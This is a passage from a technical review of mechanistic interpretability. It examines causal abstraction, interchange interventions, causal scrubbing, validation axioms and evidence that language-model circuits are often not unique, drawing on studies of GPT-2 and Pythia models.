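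The attempt to find q in n₂ and n₃ passes the reading condition but fails the intervening condition. The earlier model c = x₁ − x₂, v_out = c² fails the reading condition, even though it computes exclusive or and counts as a circuit for the exclusive-or network. The network's hidden neurons have the same values on (0, 1) and (1, 0), but c is −1 on the first and 1 on the second, so no map can recover c from those neurons. Causal abstraction therefore requires a link to the network's activations that the definition of a circuit does not.

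Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values that the simple model treats as the same. One of their own examples shows how merging values can go wrong. A network computes the larger of two positive numbers as

½(|x₁ − x₂| + x₁ + x₂),

using two neurons for the difference. They reduce these neurons to a yes-or-no variable that records whether x₁ is at least x₂ and selects the output accordingly. They call the result an abstraction, but it doesn't pass the intervening condition. Take the inputs 3 and 1, and swap in the two neurons' values from the inputs 1 and 6. The algorithm now selects x₂, which is 1, while the network outputs ½(5 + 4) = 4.5. The network uses the size of the difference, and the yes-or-no variable has discarded it.

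### Testing an algorithm with swaps

Geiger and colleagues call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. Its advantage is that the new values come from a real run, so we know which values in the algorithm they should correspond to. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

In Geiger and colleagues' main example, the input is four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm compares the first pair, then the second pair, then the two results. Geiger and colleagues wrote a network's weights by hand so that four neurons hold the first comparison and four others hold the second. There are 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each comparison.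 The network and the algorithm gave the same answer in every case.

Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so a method called distributed alignment search learns a rotation that describes the same activations along new axes. Gradient descent adjusts the axes until swapping values along some of them has the effect expected from the algorithm. For a network trained on the four-shapes task, this search found a rotation under which the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, although the algorithm was not apparent from the weights.

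The score compares only outputs. The alignment defines a cell's hidden activations on an input, whatever they are, as standing for the algorithm's value on that input. This definition fails if two inputs produce the same activations in the cell but different values in the algorithm.

### Interpretations that are nearly right

Sun and Toneva call an algorithm A an η-faithful interpretation of a circuit K if A abstracts K and their outputs differ by less than η on every input in the task. A's output therefore has to be numerical, even if its inner variables are symbols. Errors add up, so an η-faithful interpretation of an η-faithful interpretation is only 2η-faithful to the original circuit.

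The tolerance applies only to the output. The two conditions for abstraction remain all-or-nothing, whereas interchange intervention accuracy also measures partial success on swaps. The definition also doesn't require A to be readable, since every circuit is an η-faithful interpretation of itself for any η above zero.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Chan and colleagues proposed a related test, causal scrubbing, which makes swaps that should have no effect if the hypothesis is correct. If p is all that matters about n₁ and n₂, we can take their values from any input with the same p. Replacing their values on the base input (1, 2, 3) with those from (3, 0, 8), which are 6 and 0, leaves the output at 6. To test whether n₂ and n₃ stand for q, we can take their values from (7, 5, 0), which has the same q as the base input. The output changes from 6 to 4.5, so that hypothesis fails. In a real network,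 researchers make such replacements throughout the proposed algorithm and measure how much of the network's performance remains.

The test detects missing information but not unnecessary detail. Suppose someone claims that n₁ and n₂ stand for the pair (x₁, x₂) instead of the sum x₁ + x₂. The test then allows replacements only from inputs with the same x₁ and x₂. These replacements leave both neurons unchanged, so the claim passes automatically. Causal abstraction swaps in a different value of p, which tests a stronger prediction about how the output will change.

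### Four axioms and a transformer that solves 2-SAT

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* that each approach translates in only one direction and needs both. Causal abstraction maps activations to the algorithm's symbols, and causal scrubbing chooses activations for a given symbol. Palumbo and colleagues require an abstraction function α for the first direction and a concretization function γ for the second. In the example, α turns the three neurons' values into (p, x₃), and γ could turn (p, x₃) back into the activations (p, p, x₃), which have the right average.

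They divide the network and the algorithm into the same number of steps. For every step, each axiom below must hold on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

| | All steps so far | One step alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden values | Axiom 1: the algorithm, run from the start, gives the values that α reads from the network | Axiom 2: the algorithm's step, applied to what α reads before it, gives what α reads after it |
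| Final output | Axiom 3: replacing all these steps with the algorithm's leaves the network's output unchanged | Axiom 4: replacing just this step leaves the output unchanged |

The left-hand column matters because errors can accumulate. If each step alone is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, ten steps together may be wrong on as many as 10 percent, and a hundred steps together may be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues note that a well-known study of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues checked the steps individually but not combined. Researchers can check each axiom with little effort by counting the test inputs that violate it and calculating a confidence interval for ε.

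They applied the axioms to a small transformer trained on 2-SAT. Each input is a logical formula, a list of clauses such as (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂). The model has to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the training set contained 1.2 million of them.

The model has two blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP. Attention patterns showed that the first block gathers the formula's symbols into clauses. These patterns did not explain the second block, so the researchers fitted decision trees to its behaviour. They concluded that the second block evaluates the formula with different true and false values for its variables, which is feasible because five variables allow only 32 combinations. Palumbo and colleagues report that this interpretation satisfies the axioms, as does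 the published one for modular addition.

They describe the axioms as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and leave out readability because it is subjective. Researchers also have to choose α and γ separately for each interpretation. The more freedom they have in choosing, the less a good match reveals about the network.

### When the alignment does the work

The three-number network shows how much depends on the choice of map. The swap for q failed when we used n₂ and n₃, but we can describe the same activations with new coordinates:

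w₁ = (n₁ − n₂)/2

w₂ = n₂ + n₃

w₃ = n₂.

The output is now w₁ + w₂, where w₁ = x₁ and w₂ = q. If we swap in w₂ = 14 from the source run and keep the other two coordinates, the neurons become 4, 2 and 12, and the output is 15, as the algorithm predicts. The network therefore implements both algorithms exactly, one in terms of its neurons and the other in terms of simple combinations of them.

This change of coordinates loses no information, so Geiger and colleagues would call it a bijective translation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* points out that an abstraction of a model carries over to any bijective translation of that model. The two conditions therefore can't determine which coordinates are the network's own.

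*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves a much stronger result for maps of unlimited complexity. Any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs it, as far as interchange interventions can tell, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
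- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Each input has its own activations, so the map can translate them into coordinates that hold the algorithm's values and still identify the input. A swap then creates combinations of coordinates that no input produces. The map translates each combination back into activations that make the rest of the network produce the output specified by the algorithm. The swaps succeed because the map already contains the algorithm's answers. The paper describes this as an extreme form of overfitting.

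Such maps can be learned in practice. The researchers compared rotations with invertible neural networks, which can learn complicated non-linear maps. On a version of the four-shapes task with vectors instead of shapes, rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network stores its comparisons. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex map reached more than 80 percent accuracy even on a network with random, untrained weights.

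They then studied the indirect-object task in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second, and it outputs the other name. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm to untrained models of every size with near-perfect accuracy. They also matched it, less closely, to the trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these results because it assumes a network that solves the task, so the map itself must have supplied some of the ability.

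### Which maps to allow

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks store information along directions in their activations. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's progress, and they matched the algorithm almost perfectly only at the end of training. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends linear maps where researchers have reason to think the features are linear. Otherwise, researchers must weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and the paper offers no principled way to do so.

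*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations, and researchers disagree about a model trained on the board game Othello. Neuroscientists also disagree about using linear maps to match brain activity to computer models, which some find too permissive and others too restrictive. Geiger and colleagues worry that requiring linear maps could exclude real structure, and would rather treat each choice of map as a hypothesis to test.

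Another reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. In the indirect-object task, the learned non-linear maps performed poorly when the test sentences used names that were absent from training. This suggests that the maps had memorised facts about particular names, and it makes their near-perfect scores on familiar names much less impressive.

Neither remedy settles every case. Both maps for the three-number network are linear and work on all inputs. We could prefer the algorithm based on p because its map uses the network's own neurons, but then the explanation depends on a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect the output. It may be better to accept both algorithms as correct predictions about different interventions.

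### Leaving the level of detail free

Sun and Toneva ask a related question, which is when two networks have the same interpretation. Their Theorem E.1 shows that the answer is trivial if we may choose any level of detail. For two networks with the same outputs on a task, and a circuit for each, it makes three claims:

1. The two circuits have abstractions that are translations of each other.
2. Some third circuit has both of them as abstractions.
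3. If each circuit has a spare variable, one that never affects the output, the circuits themselves are translations of each other.

If any of these counted as having the same interpretation, two networks with the same outputs would always have the same interpretation.

The proof of the first claim is sound. It drops everything between input and output, which leaves the same one-step model, "compute the answer", for both networks. For the second claim, the third circuit runs the other two side by side and averages their results. This works if we match each circuit's output to the result of its own half. But raising one half's result by 2 raises the average by only 1, so neither circuit alone correctly predicts how the combined network responds to the intervention.

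The proof of the third claim packs all of one circuit's inner variables into the other's spare variable. The inner variables and the spare variable may have different numbers of dimensions, so the proof relies on the existence of one-to-one correspondences such as the one between pairs of real numbers and single real numbers. Roughly, the digits can be interleaved, so that 0.135 and 0.246 become 0.123456. Such a correspondence can't be continuous. With 0.5 as the second number, 0.1999 becomes 0.15909090 but 0.2 becomes 0.25, so a tiny change in a neuron causes a large jump in the combined number.

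Requiring maps to be continuous would block this step when the dimensions differ, but the definition of a circuit lets us add a spare variable with as many dimensions as we like, which makes the packing continuous. The invertible networks in the Pythia experiments were also continuous, and they still matched algorithms to untrained models.

The proof also has a more basic problem. Suppose one circuit first computes p = x₁ + x₂, the other first adds x₂ and x₃, and each has a spare variable that by definition can't affect its output. On the input (1, 2, 3), setting p to 9 changes the first circuit's output from 6 to 12. The proof translates p into the second circuit's spare variable, so the second circuit still outputs 6. This violates the intervening condition unless the translated intervention may also rewrite the output function. The third claim therefore needs either a different proof or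 a very loose notion of intervention. The first claim alone can support Sun and Toneva's main conclusion that researchers have to fix the level of detail and limit the permitted alignments to compare interpretations.

### Comparing sets of implementations

Their alternative compares the circuits that could implement each algorithm. They fix a set of variables, which represents an architecture, and a class Π of permitted alignments. An implementation of an algorithm A is any choice of functions for these variables that makes A an η-faithful interpretation under some alignment in Π. Two algorithms are equivalent if they have the same implementations, and approximately equivalent if every implementation of either one lies within a small distance ε of some implementation of the other.

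The class Π determines how much we can learn from this comparison. A has only one implementation if it is a full circuit and Π contains one alignment, but any circuit with the right outputs implements A if A is the one-step model and Π contains every alignment.

Listing all implementations is rarely possible, so Sun and Toneva compare the networks' activations instead. They measure the distance between two networks' activations, d_repr, by how badly a linear map turns one set into the other, in whichever direction is worse. They also prove a lower bound that is meant to link this distance to ε:

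ε ≥ (d_repr − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (Lip + 1).

Here δ₁ and δ₂ measure how far each network's layers are from being linearly interchangeable with its output, and Δ limits the difference between the two networks' outputs. Lip measures how strongly changes in a circuit can affect its activations. But a lemma in the same paper shows that d_repr is never more than δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ under these assumptions. The right-hand side of the bound is therefore never positive, so the bound excludes nothing and the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

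The method itself is called Congruity, and it works without anyone identifying the algorithms:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task.
2. Estimate p₁, the probability that a variant of the first network is closer to the first network than the second network is.
3. Estimate p₂ in the same way, with the networks' roles reversed.
4. Calculate 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

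If the two networks and their variants are indistinguishable, p₁ and p₂ are both ½ and the score is 1. If each network is always closer to its own variants, p₁ and p₂ are both 1 and the score is 0. But the score is also 1 if p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0. This could happen if the first network's variants were nearly identical and lay in the middle of the second network's widely scattered ones. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would reveal such cases.

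Sun and Toneva tested Congruity on their six hand-written algorithms for checking that a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. For example, one sorts the list and checks that odd and even numbers alternate, and another replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers and looks for repeats. They compiled each algorithm into a transformer and produced 100 variants with two to six layers and different widths. All 600 models were at least 96 percent accurate.

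Variants of the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs of different algorithms from the four that sort averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The method thus separated sorting from counting even though the architectures varied widely. However, the training procedure made each variant respond to swaps as the compiled original does, so the experiment does not show how well Congruity works on networks that learned an algorithm independently.

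The second test used GPT-2 and Pythia models, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on the indirect-object task. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by patching heads outside its circuit. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These scores agree with the earlier studies, but the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their activations differ even if they used the same algorithm. Two of the Pythia models also had unexplained similarities to GPT-2 models.

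Scores from different experiments may not be comparable. GPT-2's general next-word prediction scored 0.48 against its own method for naming parts of speech, slightly more than two different sorting algorithms scored against each other. Even a reliable high score would show only that two networks share an algorithm, and researchers would still have to work out what the algorithm is. But if a small model shares an algorithm with a larger one, they could study the small model and apply the result to the larger one.

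### Circuit findings as logical rules

*From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) proposes a common format for comparing circuits from different studies, in which each circuit has two signatures. The causal functional signature records what the circuit's components do, based on their measured effects and the roles of the tokens they act on. The architectural signature is a set of rules about the circuit's structure. A program learns these rules from examples using inductive logic programming, which finds general rules that fit known facts.

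A rule of this kind might require an attention head that feeds a later one, without naming particular layers, so that it can apply to models of any size. Researchers can compare rules using θ-subsumption. One rule subsumes another if a single substitution for its variables turns all its conditions into conditions of the other. The example rule would subsume one that also requires the later head to feed an MLP block.

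Aljaafari and colleagues report that the learned rules separated circuits by structure better than standard methods for comparing graphs, and carried over to models of other sizes and families. The functional signatures also distinguished tasks in which attention heads copy information from tasks in which MLP blocks bind pieces of information. A shared structural rule is weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than a successful swap, because two circuits with the same connections can compute different functions.

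## Whether a behaviour has only one circuit

Researchers often refer to "the circuit" for a task, which assumes that a network performs the task in one way and that a good enough search will find it. Chen and colleagues call this assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis. They point out that common benchmarks also rely on it. Some score a circuit by how closely it resembles a known correct one, and others reward the smallest circuit that still performs the task.

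The definition of a circuit does not guarantee that a behaviour has only one. In the six-node graph used earlier to compare versions of minimality, two of the subset-minimal circuits, g₁ alone and g₂ with g₄, share no nodes. Changing the basis or adding useless variables would produce more variants. The practical question is how often trained networks contain circuits that differ in substance.

Different networks may also perform the same task differently. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares language models with about a billion parameters from several families, and concludes that "the circuit for capability X" is not the same across them. Each network could still have exactly one circuit for a given task, and most circuit research relies on this narrower claim.

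### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or. The network was small enough for them to test all its subgraphs, running each one with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 subgraphs that gave the right answer on all the test data.

They then looked for interpretations in which every neuron computes a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They divided each neuron's range of activations into values that count as a gate output of 0 and values that count as 1. They accepted an interpretation if the gate outputs in each layer determined those in the next. The 85 circuits had 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 each.

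The small exclusive-or network used throughout shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. On the network's four inputs, v₁ is 0, 1, 1 and 2. If we set a threshold between 0 and 1, v₁ computes OR, and if we set it between 1 and 2, v₁ computes AND. Only OR works, because v₂ already computes AND, and two copies of AND can't distinguish (0, 0) from (0, 1). If we replace v₁ with two identical neurons, each with half of v₁'s output weight, we can interpret both as OR, or either one as AND and the other as OR, so the same arithmetic has three interpretations.

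Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite order, starting with two algorithms for exclusive or, then searching for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables perfectly under swaps. They found 159 such alignments, with at least one for each algorithm.

The 85 circuits probably represent fewer than 85 separate mechanisms. The count did not require minimality, so it can include both a circuit and the same circuit with an unnecessary edge. Even so, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit did not identify a unique explanation.

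As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, although the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30 percent of the components. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations for up to four gates, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons.

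A larger network for telling handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. Adding all the earlier layers to any one of these gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits.

### Two sheaves for one task

Chen and colleagues looked for multiple circuits in GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. After DiscoGP had found one sheaf, R, which performs the task with all other edges set to zero, they ran it again with an extra penalty for reusing R's edges:

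L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ p_e, summed over the edges e in R.

Here |E| is the number of edges in the full graph, and p_e is the search's current probability of keeping edge e.

This produced two sheaves, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name in every test sentence. They share 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the edges that appear in either. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, involving grammar and Python documentation, pairs of accurate sheaves overlapped by 5 to 11 percent.

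However, these sheaves are not independent copies of the mechanism. When Chen and colleagues removed either one and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46 percent, slightly worse than guessing. The two sheaves share 96 edges, so removing the first still leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges in place. Either the shared edges are essential, or edges outside both sheaves interfere with the second when they are active. DiscoGP's objective also makes this result more likely, because one of its terms rewards subgraphs whose removal prevents the network from doing the task.

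The researchers then ran 20 searches with the penalty. The sheaves had 929 edges on average and were right in 99.6 percent of sentences, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20 sheaves, compared with 20 edges without the penalty. Chen and colleagues consider this overlap negligible, but 20 random sets of the same size as the sheaves would almost never all share even one edge. A set of 11 edges obtained by intersecting sheaves was also right in more than 90 percent of sentences on its own.

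Those 11 edges contain a sheaf of only three, which was right in 86.7 percent of sentences. The three edges form a single chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to the values of attention head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and then to the output.

Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, a head that lowers the logits of names it attends to. In the three-edge sheaf, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it may spread its attention across the sentence. It would then lower the repeated name's logit more than the other name's, because the repeated name occurs twice. If so, the sheaf gets most answers right without the steps that Wang and colleagues found for detecting the repetition and directing attention away from it.

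The three edges seem important to the sheaves that perform the whole task. Removing them from the earlier sheaves reduced average accuracy to 52.3 percent, and searches without them never found a sheaf with more than 80 percent accuracy. In the full model, removing any one of the three had almost no effect, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31 percent.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no edge is indispensable. They divided the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, and found accurate circuits for each group without any of the three edges. But this split makes the task easier, because the correct name always comes first in one group and second in the other. A circuit for one group can therefore select the name by its position rather than by which name is repeated.

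### The subset-sum argument

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Their argument treats a circuit's effect on the output as a sum of separate contributions from its edges. There are so many ways to choose the edges that some very different choices should have nearly the same sum. The steps are:

1. Record how much each edge changes each of the model's relevant outputs on each prompt. With N prompts and m outputs, this gives D = Nm numbers per edge.
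2. Consider all circuits with s edges from a graph with E edges. If no edge changes any number by more than B, each of a circuit's D totals lies between −sB and sB.
3. Divide this range into intervals of width δ. The totals can then fall into at most K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ combinations of intervals, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. If there are more than K circuits, at least two fall into the same combination, so their totals differ by at most δ. If there are enough circuits per combination, two of them also have few edges in common.
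5. If both circuits' logits are within δ of the full model's, and the model's top answer always leads by more than 2δ, both circuits give the same answers as the model.

The argument leaves out normalisation and assumes that the edges' effects are additive. These simplifications are reasonable for small changes to a network, but the sheaves leave out about 96 percent of the edges, which is a large change. The argument also has a gap between its last two steps. Two circuits in the same combination agree with each other, but both could be wrong, and the theorem assumes without proof that they are close to the full model.

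The counting condition is also demanding. In the proof, each head or MLP block has one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges. If a single edge can change an output by as much as δ, there are more circuits than combinations only when D is at most about 20, which means 20 prompts with one number each. The limit rises to about 640 for the full graph of 32,491 edges and circuits of 1,158 edges. The argument makes multiple circuits plausible, but it does not prove that they exist for a large and varied set of prompts.

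### Different edges with the same function

If two circuits have different edges, researchers may conclude that they work differently. Makou and colleagues tested this inference on a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model has to predict the target word.

The researchers grouped words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data. A fifth condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three times per condition with new words each time, which produced 75 circuits.

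The circuits differed, and those for rare words were larger in all but the smallest model. To find out whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the edges found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy improved in that condition and in the others.

| Parameters | Edge overlap between conditions | Gain in own condition | Gain in other conditions |
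|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 76% | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 160 million | 56% | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| 410 million | 43% | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| 1 billion | 47% | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| 1.4 billion | 37% | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

Edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. The same number of random edges added at most 3 points. Edges helped slightly more in their own condition, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers used zeros instead of patched values, although the circuits in the larger models then barely worked. Makou and colleagues call the pattern "phantom specialization". They repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement and again found that the circuits differed in structure but worked in other conditions.

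Much of the circuits' accuracy comes from edges that can replace one another. If two edges can do the same job, some searches will select one and some the other, so neither will appear in every circuit. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the edges common to all five conditions had only 14 percent of the full circuits' accuracy. But the edges that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

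Source-level scoring hides this. In the largest model, it raised the accuracy of the edges shared by all five conditions from about 12 percent to about 97 percent, making this small set look like a nearly complete circuit.

A test can also miss real differences, so Makou and colleagues built a case where they knew the mechanisms differed. They trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or recall an answer memorised during training, depending on the first token. In six models, removing attention heads damaged copying but not recall, while removing MLP blocks did the reverse.

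The same search and transfer tests separated the two rules in all six. Edge overlap was 79 percent between repeated circuits for the same rule and 21 percent between circuits for different rules, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms when the difference is this large, though differences in a pretrained model might be subtler.

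Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts with rare and common words. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because the swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model. By then the activations may already contain the answer, regardless of how the network computed it.

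### When the method changes the circuit

How researchers compare circuits can matter as much as how they search for them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in simple logical proofs. They compared a normal model with one in which three quarters of the weights were zero. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the extracted graph.

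The two lists had an overlap of 0.67, where 1 means identical, but this is weak evidence that the models use many of the same heads. Many of the 1,024 heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, which could put the same heads on both lists. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, with the graphs and scores unchanged. Groups of connections had an overlap of 0.16, about the same as in a random comparison.

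Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of graph, including a compact circuit and a larger graph that also contains the components around it. Within each kind, they ranked models with different training histories by circuit size. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or changed how they represented queries and keys. The searches may still have found different components, because the ranking compares only size.

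In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven analysis choices at once for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, including the search objective, the ablation, the measure of success and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of their edges.

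Mahale wanted to know whether such circuits could support the technical documentation that the European Union requires for high-risk AI systems. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers. The statements differed for 73 percent of pairs of circuits. The most common statement, produced for 41 percent of the circuits, was that many components in early layers perform the task. The next most common, produced for 28 percent, was that a few components in late layers perform it.

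Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed less often, in 68 percent of pairs, but this comparison is misleading because every random circuit with at least 1,000 edges touches every component, so all such circuits produce the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, those found by the searches disagreed in 27 percent of pairs, and random circuits in 42 percent. The searches therefore find something about the model, although the result still depends heavily on the method.

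### Do the circuits make the same mistakes?

Mahale argues that different searches do not find interchangeable circuits. Interchangeable circuits should be right and wrong on the same prompts, but Mahale measured a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 means two circuits agree only as often as expected by chance given their accuracies, and 1 means they always agree.

Many of these circuits could barely do the task. This weakens the objection, because disagreement among circuits that perform near chance reveals little about circuits that work. Average accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 percent depending on circuit size, and guessing gives 50 percent. About a third of the circuits had only ten edges. More than half of all the circuits had passed a test of comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much damage removing a circuit causes, not how well the circuit works alone.

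But the objection also applies to circuits that do work. In Makou and colleagues' four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 percent of prompts. The circuits were 88 to 96 percent accurate on average, so if their errors were unrelated, this would happen on about 79 to 92 percent of prompts, nearly the same range. The circuits are therefore interchangeable in the sense that they are about equally accurate in every condition. This is weaker than showing that they perform the same computation, which should also produce similar mistakes.

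### Redundancy, loose criteria or noise

There are three main explanations for why researchers find so many circuits, and each makes a different prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The network has several ways to do the task | It can still do the task after losing a whole circuit |
| The criteria for a circuit are too loose | Stricter criteria lead to more similar circuits |
| The search is noisy | Changes that have nothing to do with the task alter the circuit |

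Some redundancy exists, as with the backup name movers in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found a broader version, which they named the hydra effect. When they removed an important attention head or layer, another component compensated.

Chen and colleagues argue that their sheaves differ from backups because the sheaves are all active when the model runs normally, while backups become important only after damage. Their experiments do not establish this, because a sheaf that works when every other edge is set to zero may contribute little, or do something else, when the rest of the network is running.

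The evidence is also against complete duplicates. Removing either of Chen and colleagues' sheaves stopped the model from doing the task, and removing any of Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits left accuracy below 0.5 percent. A network with a second, separate circuit should have continued to work, unless the remaining edges interfered with it. It seems more likely that the circuits depend on some common parts and that the network has several substitutes for the other parts. Makou and colleagues say their results are consistent with multiple pathways but do not prove they exist.

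Loose criteria explain part of the variation. Chen and colleagues ran the Edge Pruning method with two different objectives on the indirect-object task. When the circuit only had to produce the right name, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6 percent. When it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the least similar pair overlapped by 34 percent. Many subgraphs can give "Mary" a higher probability than "John", but fewer can also reproduce the model's other predictions.

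The number of circuits can also depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models. It finds that alternative circuits are common when the model has low confidence in its answer and less common when it has high confidence. The subset-sum argument by itself predicts the opposite. A larger lead for the top answer allows larger errors, so a confident model could have more circuits that give the right answer.

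Noise in the search also clearly affects which edges a circuit contains. ACDC tests the attention heads in each layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues changed only this order, the circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every run and 608 appeared in at least one. Makou and colleagues repeated the search with new words from the same frequency band. In their largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of edges appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit was about as accurate on the other runs' prompts as on its own.

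The explanations overlap. A search that removes edges one at a time is most sensitive to small changes when several edges are almost equally useful, so an unstable result may be a sign of redundancy. Makou and colleagues found that edges specific to one condition tended to rank close to or below the importance cut-off, while edges common to every condition ranked well above it. A looser criterion can also allow more edges to substitute for one another.

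### What to report instead of one circuit

Makou and colleagues recommend treating a circuit as one member of an equivalence class, a set of subgraphs that differ in structure but have the same function. How useful this is depends on what "the same function" means. If it means giving the same answers on the task, then every circuit that passes the test belongs to the class, including the three-edge sheaf on the sentences it gets right. The class would be more informative if its members had to respond alike to new inputs and to interventions.

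To find the stable part, they suggest running the search at least three times, or at least five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. In their experiments, combining runs this way raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Requiring an edge to appear in every run would be too strict, because it would discard edges that have substitutes.

When circuits from two conditions differ, the researchers recommend testing each circuit in the other condition before claiming that the mechanisms differ. They also recommend scoring only the selected edges.

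Published claims should also include the choices behind them. Sheng and Fu ask researchers to state:

- which graph they report, and how they represent queries and keys;
- the extraction rule and threshold;
- how they score components and break ties;
- whether they compare heads, connections or something else;
- the random baseline and any control experiments.

Mahale goes further and proposes that researchers repeat the analysis under every combination of choices they consider defensible, then publish the share of results that support their claim. Mahale's most lenient standard requires 80 percent agreement, and the statements about GPT-2 fell well short of that. The share depends on which choices researchers include, so they would have to justify their list. It also gives weak methods the same weight as strong ones unless researchers first exclude circuits that can't perform the task.

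Whether researchers need a unique circuit depends on what they want to do with it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An explanation may be good enough if it predicts how a model will behave or lets someone control it. If researchers want a unique explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that account for all the network's states and give causal reasons for leaving components out.

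A claim about a circuit can be useful even if the circuit is not unique. Sheng and Fu identified components that appeared in circuits for proofs that combine several logical rules but not in circuits for the individual rules. In a sparse model, removing these components reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the individual rules stayed above 99 percent. The components therefore matter for combining rules, even if another search would have selected a somewhat different set.
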